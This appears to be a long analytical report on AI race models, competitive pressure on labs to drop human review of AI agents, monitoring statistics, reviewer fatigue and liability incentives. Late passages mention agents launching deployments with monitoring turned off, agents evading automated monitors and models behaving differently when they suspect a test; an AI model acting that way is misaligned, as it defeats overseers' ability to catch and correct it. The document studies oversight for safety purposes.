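Whether developers will choose safety is another matter. Take one that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, it gets half the prize or nothing. If it is unsafe, it gets all or half, v times sooner, subject to the risk of a setback. Safe conduct is the better bet only when 1/2 > (1 − p)·v·(1 + 1/2), or

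p > 1 − 1/(3v)

For v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, speed is better for both developers, and they choose it. Above 0.78, they act safely without any help. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where both developers would be better off acting safely but unsafe conduct spreads.

The dilemma zone remains even when the speed advantage is small. At v = 1.01, where unsafe developers are only 1% faster, it runs from 0.01 to 0.67. The rivals in this model are equally skilled and nothing is left to chance, so the faster one takes the whole prize however small its advantage. In the 2013 model, luck and skill usually decide the race, so developers always keep a check that slows them little enough. Reducing the slowdown from checking therefore helps a great deal in the 2013 model but hardly at all in this one.

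Long races favour safety because the earnings from each round matter more than the prize. Detection then has a strong effect, because a developer earns nothing in any round in which customers or regulators find out that its product is unsafe. A high enough chance of detection keeps unsafe developers rare. In some long races in the model, developers are too safe, since the risk is low and everyone would gain from faster work. In short races, extra competitors widen the dilemma zone, just as they tighten the price limit in the 2013 model.

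### Slowing down together

In both models, the danger falls mainly on the winner or the careless. The incentives differ if one firm's recklessness can ruin them all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. For a checkability requirement, the threshold can be thought of as the most capable system whose plans people can still check.

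A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at the smaller rate β as its rival's rises. A firm that races instead of pacing itself along the threshold gains 1 − g in speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit growth increases by (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival races, a firm that holds back gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. The firms' choices depend on how these two amounts compare with the hazard, which is the rate of disaster when both race.

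| Hazard of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two amounts | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. These values put the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9, which falls between them. If the firms start level, each gets 0.40 in the model's units when both pace themselves and 0.345 when both race. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 if it never slows down, and 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing and then starts racing again. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only 1.5%, but it still does better to keep racing.

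In this middle region, the firms race even though both would be better off if both slowed down, which they could do if each trusted the other. They can enforce a slowdown by racing forever once either one breaks away. In the low-hazard region, assurances don't help because both firms prefer to race. Outsiders may still suffer from the race, since the firms count only their own lost profits. A promise to keep human checks can therefore work only if the firms stand to lose a lot in a disaster, and here too their own estimate of the danger matters.

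Faster safety progress lowers both limits and makes pacing easier to sustain. This is a reason to develop better checking tools even if they don't make checks cheaper, because a firm that has them gives up less by staying within what people can check.

### What pulls the laboratories forward

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the incentive to race. Gan models three AI laboratories during a "takeoff", the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate, but it delays the rewards and may let a rival take the commercial prize.

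Gan asks how much safer a month's delay must make the takeoff before a laboratory will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The reduction in H that a racing laboratory demands for each month is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later), π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake, and κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, and the total comes to about 8.3% a month. It has three parts:

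| Source of the pull | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Harm to the other laboratories | 0.50 |
| The contest for the prize | 7.5 |

The second part arises because a catastrophe would destroy all three laboratories' stakes, but each laboratory considers only its own loss. Under a common rule that set the same research share for all three, only the first part would remain. At these rates, a racing laboratory would keep a check that delayed it by a week only if the check reduced cumulative hazard by about 0.02. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0006 would be enough.

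In Gan's main case, racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months with a 6% chance. Removing the contest first closes 91% of that gap in risk. Removing it after making each laboratory count the harm to the others closes only 39%, and the average over the two orders is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, these shares fall to 69%, 20% and 44%, so on average harm to others becomes a slightly larger cause than the contest.

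The figure of 7.5 is much less solid than the formula. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing on research, then chose the value of κ that produces this result. This method attributes to the contest whatever part of the assumed speed the other two causes can't explain, including any racing that happens because laboratories underestimate the danger or because their governments want them to race. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed.

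The result for one laboratory acting alone seems more useful, although it depends on the same inputs. If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He estimates it will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If they raised every laboratory's safety share from 5% of computing to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, while the laboratories increased research to 75% of computing.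 With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. If the audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

The estimate is a little too pessimistic about human checks, because a company can race and still have an auditor who notices when nobody is reading the AI's plans. Gan's model has no such auditor and does not measure how well the accord's controls would work. But it suggests that any check that slows a company down would remain a burden, because speed would still be rewarded.

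In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race towards artificial general intelligence when the market is above a critical size, even though they expect to lose by achieving it. In some settings, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor improve the outcome, and all of these change what a firm gains by being fast.

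### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. Several later models suggest the opposite, and the disagreement matters for any scheme that would have companies disclose their progress.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager trace the earlier result to the assumptions that the more capable team is certain to win and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. They relax the first by adding chance. In their model, a race is more decisive when greater capability leads to victory more reliably. In an indecisive race, luck outweighs any small advantage from cutting corners, so everyone stays safe whatever they know about capabilities. As the race becomes more decisive, the danger is at first greatest when each side knows only its own capability, since a competitor may wrongly believe that it is behind.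 Public knowledge of capabilities becomes the most dangerous case only in a highly decisive race.

They relax the second assumption by letting the loser's precautions count too. Weak competitors then become more careful, because their conduct matters even if they lose, but everyone is also tempted to leave the precautions to others. The temptation has the larger effect, so the risk rises.

In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it releases its new system. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build up a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.6 of the model's time units at a constant hazard of 0.9, and less than 0.1 at a hazard of 0.6. So the lower the hazard,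 the sooner each firm needs to see what the other is doing. In the high-hazard region, pacing can survive any delay.

Faster detection isn't always an improvement, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops development can't start again, and the danger disappears once both firms have stopped. If news of a stop travels slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can't influence a rival who hasn't noticed. If news travels fast enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. But with quick detection, a firm also loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first. When firms have moderate trust in each other's good sense, a small improvement in detection can therefore destroy an agreement to stop together, while a larger improvement can restore it.

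Gan considers a third kind of disclosure, in which laboratories publish their research findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so the race disappears, and each laboratory's work advances the frontier for all of them. In this ideal case, they voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it also reaches foreign rivals, whom Gan's model omits.

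These models disagree less than they seem to, because they are about different information. In the 2013 model, teams learn who is strong and then choose once, with no chance to respond to each other's choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm learns whether its rival has broken away and can punish it. A firm that knows its rivals' strength can tell when it needs to cut corners. Cutting corners becomes less profitable when rivals can see it and respond. This suggests that companies would do better to reveal whether they still check their systems' plans than to reveal exactly how capable those systems are. In practice the two are hard to separate, since an inspector who sees the plans will learn a lot about the system that wrote them.

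### People and language models in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like that of Han and colleagues. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company. In every round, each chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 points instead of 0.6 against an unsafe rival. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each time.

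The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The winner then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the share of their moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser did not face this risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to act more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but the unsafe share was 56% in both groups. They also expected each person's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and its unsafe share was higher, at 64%.

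The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk had so little effect. In a nine-round game in the 90% group, against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it, and can expect about 99 points. The best course is to stay half a step ahead, so the rival's moves matter more than the maximum risk. As in the short race of Han and colleagues, a very small speed advantage is enough to win the whole prize.

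Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, which are weaker evidence. The clearest was that the odds of an unsafe move were roughly twice as high when the rival had just made one. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, falling behind was associated with more unsafe play, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates link falling behind to less unsafe play. In a simpler version that ignored the players' previous moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't separate the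 effect of competition from the effect of the higher pay in each round.

For human checks, the rival's influence is the more worrying finding. It suggests that if a company is seen to drop its checks, competitors could copy it one after another, even those that are not behind. This could also discourage the first company from dropping its checks, but only if it expects to be copied and would suffer from it. The experiment left out one way that copying could hurt the first company, because an unsafe player endangered only its own winnings.

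In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, recorded how often seven language models chose the unsafe move in the first five rounds of the same game. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People in the original experiment chose it 56% of the time.

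People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. A program grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven typical patterns, leaving about 13% of the sequences that fitted none. People used all eleven patterns, while most of the models kept to a few. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so the level of risk affected it strongly, though it had mattered little to people. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in how much its moves depended on the rival's previous move.

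Pham and colleagues told the models to play as either a risk-averse or a risk-loving executive. Switching from the risk-averse instruction to the risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let a model decide how much checking to do, the answer might depend mostly on a sentence in the prompt.

These choices may not reflect much strategy. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters could change its play. Pham and colleagues did not run the full version of this test on the seven main models, and stronger models probably do better. They also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models, and unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number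 of players. This doesn't refute the theory, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

### If skipping checks does not bring speed

All of these models assume that a competitor who drops precautions moves faster. Dropping human checks often speeds up the next hour's work, but it is less clear that it speeds up the next year's. In the MONA experiments the restriction improved the results, and Anthropic's employees kept checking because mistakes would have been worse for them than the delay. If a check saves more time in repairs than it takes, it raises the score in the 2013 model, and even a bitter rival has no reason to drop it. Competitors then have reason to drop only the checks that guard against rare or distant harms, or harms to other people, and those are the checks for which society most needs a rule.

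However, a firm acts on what it believes. If its managers think that reviewers are slowing them down, they may drop the reviews whether or not that makes the firm faster, and they may take a long time to find out whether it did.

The other large assumption is that there is one prize, or at least that arriving first brings a lasting advantage. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues instead that competition in AI has no finish line, and that rivals copy a leader's knowledge so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up. AI products also show few of the network effects that let an early leader keep its customers.

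If that is right, commercial competition looks more like the long race of Han and colleagues, in which steady earnings favour safe developers. The race in Gan's model is already less than winner-takes-all, since a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time. If a head start mattered half as much as he assumes, the laboratories would cut their research share from 50% to 8%, and the takeoff would last 29 months instead of 18. But the chance of catastrophe would still be 49%, because each laboratory would still ignore the harm to the others and gain something by being early.

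The assumption of a single prize fits some contests better than others. A firm that sells programming agents can lose a customer this month and win another next month. But a company that expects AI to take over AI research may believe that a lead of a few months would become permanent. If it does, it will act as if there were one prize, even if there isn't.

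## Are AI companies already giving up human checks?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives a hypothetical account of how companies could stop checking their AI systems. At first, people check the output carefully. After months or years without an error, the company drops the checks "in the name of efficiency". It then gives its AI vaguer goals, such as running a whole marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose ground to competitors. Hendrycks described this story as "far from certain", but he thought the pressure behind it was real.

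He describes that pressure as natural selection. Selection acts on anything that varies, keeps its traits over time and does better or worse because of them. Companies use AI in different ways, keep what works and copy each other. An AI with weaker constraints has more options, so it and the company that uses it will tend to do better. Oversight can become rare this way without anyone deciding it is worthless.

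Selection among companies is slow, however, unless checking is very expensive. Suppose that companies without checks grow faster than the rest by a rate δ a year. The ratio of their market share to everyone else's then grows as e^(δt), and the time they need to go from a tenth of the market to half is

t = ln 9 / δ

With an advantage of 5% a year, that takes 44 years, and with 50% it takes a little over four. Checks can disappear much faster when managers copy competitors or fear losing customers, because a manager can drop a check this month to avoid losing customers next year. If checks disappear within months at companies that are still growing, it is because managers chose to drop them, not because careful companies went out of business.

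The start of the story, in which a clean record persuades a company to stop checking, makes sense for small errors. If reviewers look at n outputs and find nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident that they would find fault with fewer than about 3/n of such outputs. After 3,000 clean outputs, that is one in 1,000, which is good enough for marketing copy but not for a mistake that could ruin the company. The record also contains only the errors that reviewers noticed. If they notice a share d of them, the true rate could be as high as

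3 / (d·n)

In Anthropic's trial of permission requests, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers with that catch rate find no problems in 3,000 outputs, one in every 136 could still be bad. Poor checking therefore produces a clean record, which makes the check look unnecessary.

### Work, review and decisions

In November 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of what the leading companies have handed over to AI agents so far. The paper describes a handoff in which agents take over AI research, then its review, and finally the decisions about what to study and what to release. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues expect competition to push companies to complete this handoff, and they report that the companies themselves expect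 to do so in 2027 or 2028.

AI companies have gone furthest in handing over the work itself. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its programs, up from the 80% that The Next Web reported in June in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But this is weak evidence about how much people check, since they can read and reject code that they didn't write.

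A better measure is how much of a task people leave to the AI. Anthropic uses a scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

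By this definition, people still approve the results of the work that Claude leads, so the 26% measures how much work people have stopped doing themselves rather than how much they have stopped checking. But they no longer see the small choices made along the way, which makes it harder to judge whether to approve the final result.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation, so an AI system judged how much AI systems had done. If the rating model has a consistent bias, the measured level of automation may be wrong, but its steep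 rise is probably real.

Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce between 50 and 100 million a week. People in this process read about one in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that OpenAI sent between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions to a person for review.

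These numbers describe a search for dangerous behaviour, and at Anthropic they cover only its most-used internal platform. They don't count checks by engineers who read plans in their own sessions or by colleagues who review changes before they are merged. Most Anthropic employees said they actively supervised most of the work they gave Claude, so total human checking must be far larger than 50 transcripts a week.

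The share that people read can also shrink without anyone reading less. If people keep reading 50 transcripts a week while the agents' output grows tenfold, the share falls by 90%. Much of this activity is the kind that people never checked and never could have. In August 2026, another of Anthropic's monitors examined more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. At ten seconds per decision, the same job would need nearly 17,000 full-time human reviewers.

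Whether 50 transcripts are enough depends on how the company picks them. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts in a typical week show something serious. People would see all 20 if the automated ranking were perfect, but only about one every two years if it were no better than chance. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people see them, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review that follows.

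Companies have handed decisions over to AI less than any other part of the work. Their staff still set the general direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but it hasn't said which. Pistillo and colleagues go further than this evidence in their summary, where they describe safety assessments and release decisions as increasingly handed off. In their section on decisions, they find that these are still under human control.

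### Where people remain involved

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. This figure and Anthropic's 90% could both be true of the same team, because Anthropic counted who wrote the code while Google DeepMind counted how often a person had to help.

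The 88% figure is also weak evidence that DeepMind is holding back. It measures how often the work needs a person, and that share will fall as models improve even if the company's attitude to oversight stays the same. Stronger evidence would be people continuing to check work that would probably have been fine without them.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better example of restraint. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger capabilities.

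In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week training delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Smaller research at Anthropic and work at its rivals continue during the delay. The estimate covers only the benefit to the world, and Anthropic may lose much more than three days of sales by starting a model six weeks late. The delay therefore counts somewhat against the simplest version of Hendrycks's prediction, because a company facing strong competitors accepted a commercial cost for safety without waiting for them to do the same. It doesn't show that the company would accept that cost every month, as a permanent checking rule would require.

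A few days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own successors. Yet Anthropic also says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. The two are compatible as long as oversight keeps up with the delegation, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it does.

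METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could have helped other developers move faster. Rivalry therefore makes it harder to see whether companies are giving up human checks.

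### How a check can empty

A company can keep requiring human approval while its reviewers lose the judgement that makes their approval useful. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents gradually damages the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper reports no new experiment, but it reviews other people's studies and brings together several effects that reinforce each other.

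An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, judge the agent's accuracy and foresee the possible consequences of its actions, often all at once. The evidence they need is scattered across the agent's reasoning, tool choices, changes of plan and messages to other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers.

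An emergency would make this worse. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 transcripts a week, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. People would probably work faster, but reading is only part of the delay. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it.

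Reviewers also struggle to stay attentive when errors are rare. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and a reviewer handles 200 a day, they will see about one dangerous request per working week. Someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and finishes sooner. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue. They also describe shortcuts that experienced programmers take, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The first shortcut would directly undermine a requirement that humans can check AI strategies.

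Over-trust is easier to measure, and the clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

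In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI system breaks down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and zero in the last block. Each block used the same ten recordings in a different order, so the task never got harder.

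Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to make their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. This is often proposed as a way to keep reviewers independent, but it didn't help. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but many then abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own judgement.

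The last block was an odd test, because the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture, and a real system seldom goes from good to always wrong within an hour. Participants also had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. Still, the result suggests that adding a step to human review may not protect it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic points of friction", along with rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. A pause for independent judgement is one such point of friction, but in this trial people formed a judgement during the pause and then abandoned it.

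Skill may also fade when people stop using it. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a study of 1,443 procedures that doctors carried out without AI. Their detection rate was about six percentage points lower after they got used to working with AI. Their workload had also grown, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

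Careless approvals may also harm an AI company's next model, because developers commonly train language models on people's feedback. If those approvals enter the training data, the model can learn to produce whatever tired reviewers let through.

### Code review in ordinary firms

Some firms outside the AI laboratories have deliberately ended human review of code. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, described one in February 2026. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, set up a small team whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing the code. The team writes scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do and hides them from the coding agents. Other AI models then judge whether the finished software satisfies the scenarios.

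People write the scenarios, so a weak form of the checkability requirement remains, and the agents can't tailor their code to the test. But the scenarios don't protect against behaviour they don't cover, such as a hidden weakness that an attacker could use, which is a considerable gap for a company that sells security.

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon had added a human check after a run of outages, some of which involved AI-assisted changes. According to the report, the company told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed parts of the report, including how large a role AI had played.

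Two cases can't show which way most firms are going, but they fit the idea that companies give up checks more easily when the harm is slow to appear or falls on others. An outage on a shopping site costs its owner sales within minutes, and engineers can trace it to a particular change. A security flaw may stay hidden for years, and then customers bear much of the damage. If ordinary firms restore their checks only after immediate, traceable harm to themselves, their experience provides little evidence about dangers that give no early warning.

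### What caused the change?

Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to give up human checks. As agents take over more of the work, the remaining human steps account for more of the total time (an instance of Amdahl's law), so removing them becomes more tempting. They add that the temptation is greatest when an early lead could become permanent, as Anthropic has suggested it might. The argument is reasonable, but they don't test it against other explanations. For example, a company without rivals would also want to get more work done for less money.

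*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares governance documents, public statements and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It concludes that ethical oversight inside companies can lose its influence while it still formally exists. For example, shorter development cycles leave less time for review, and ethics teams may be able to give advice but not stop a release. All four companies face strong competition, so the study has no company under less competition to compare them with. Its method was also not meant to establish causes.

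Companies may instead be replacing human checks with better ones. The automated check in Anthropic's permission trial caught far more dangerous commands than people did. In an article in the medical journal JAMA, which Medical Economics reported on in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding people to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. One co-author, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI, but the heart-sound trial gives the argument some support. When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants using it were right only 81% of the time.

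The same trial shows what a company loses when it removes people. Once the AI was always wrong, people using it were still right 58% of the time. In the first block they lowered accuracy by about 9 points compared with the AI alone, and in the last block they raised it by 58. If every diagnosis counts equally and the AI is always in one of these two states, people improve the average only if it is completely broken more than about 13% of the time:

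8.55 / (8.55 + 58.33) ≈ 0.13

The case for removing people looks strong on average accuracy, since few companies would keep using a system that failed so often, but the average is a poor guide if one undetected failure could be catastrophic. Agents may also find ways around an automated monitor. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that its own agents had launched deployments with monitoring turned off. Human review is partly insurance against such failures, so it can look like a waste of money when nothing goes wrong.

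These explanations lead to different expectations about where checks disappear and what would bring them back.

| Main cause | Checks disappear first | Checks return |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Where competitors are closest | When rivals keep them too |
| Cost saving | Where review costs the firm more than errors do, with or without rivals | When errors become expensive |
| Better monitors | Where monitors catch more than people did | When monitors miss what people would catch |

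The existing evidence suggests that companies give work to agents mainly to save money. Agents write code quickly and cheaply, so even a monopoly would use them. AI has also replaced people in monitoring agents, in large part because nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week. Rivalry probably affects how fast companies make these changes and how much they will spend on reviewers, but no published figure separates its effect from those of cost and scale.

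A coordinated slowdown would help test whether competition is why AI companies have people review so little of their agents' work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of development. If several companies slowed down together and each then had people review more, rivalry would probably explain why they had reviewed so little before. If the amount of review barely changed, cost or the quality of the monitors would be a better explanation. Anthropic's six-week delay is only a weak test because its rivals have not stopped.

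Dated internal company records would also help. If reviews got shorter in the weeks after a competitor released a strong model, and grew longer again when the company regained its lead, that would suggest rivalry was the cause. If they got shorter whenever the price of running agents fell, that would suggest cost was. Nobody outside the companies has such records, and the companies have commercial reasons not to release them.

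To find out whether automated monitors check better, someone has to plant errors and count how many get through. Pistillo and colleagues propose doing this across all of a company's agent activity, using flaws such as a code change with a backdoor. They would also give decision-makers some deliberately bad proposals and measure how many they reject, which would test for rubber-stamping more directly than asking people whether they had read the proposals. American airport security already projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results the regulator knows but the labs don't.

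If a larger share of planted flaws got past both monitors and people as companies cut human review, the companies would have given up some of the check. Otherwise, they would have replaced it with something at least as good at catching those flaws. The results would probably make the checks look somewhat better than they are, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss.

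## Do liability and customers make checking pay?

A company may want to stop checking its AI's plans to save money and keep up with rivals. But it may still profit from checking if it would have to pay for the harm that the checks prevent, or if customers pay more for checked work.

### What a liable firm would do

Suppose a human check costs a firm 2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a 100 million loss from 5% to 1%. The expected loss falls from 5 million to 1 million a year, so the check saves 4 million. A firm that has to pay the whole loss keeps the check and is 2 million a year better off.

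Firms often pay less than the full loss. Victims may never learn who harmed them, or may settle for little because a trial costs too much. If the firm ends up paying 40% of losses, the check saves it only 1.6 million, and it drops the check. A firm with only 30 million to lose also drops the check, because it would go bankrupt before it paid the rest, and the check saves it only 4% of 30 million, or 1.2 million. In both cases the check would still prevent 4 million of expected harm, but most of the benefit would go to other people.

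A firm that cares only about profit keeps the check when

(p₀ − p₁) × min(s·L, A) > c + r

Here p₀ is the chance of the loss without the check, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss, s is the share the firm pays, and A is the most it can lose. The price of the check is c, and r is the profit that goes to faster rivals. If r is zero, the firm in the example keeps the check only if it stands to lose more than 50 million. The table gives the firm's yearly gain from keeping the check, in millions.

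| What the firm pays | No profit lost to rivals | 1 million lost | 3 million lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 40% of the loss | −0.4 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| At most 30 million | −0.8 | −1.8 | −3.8 |

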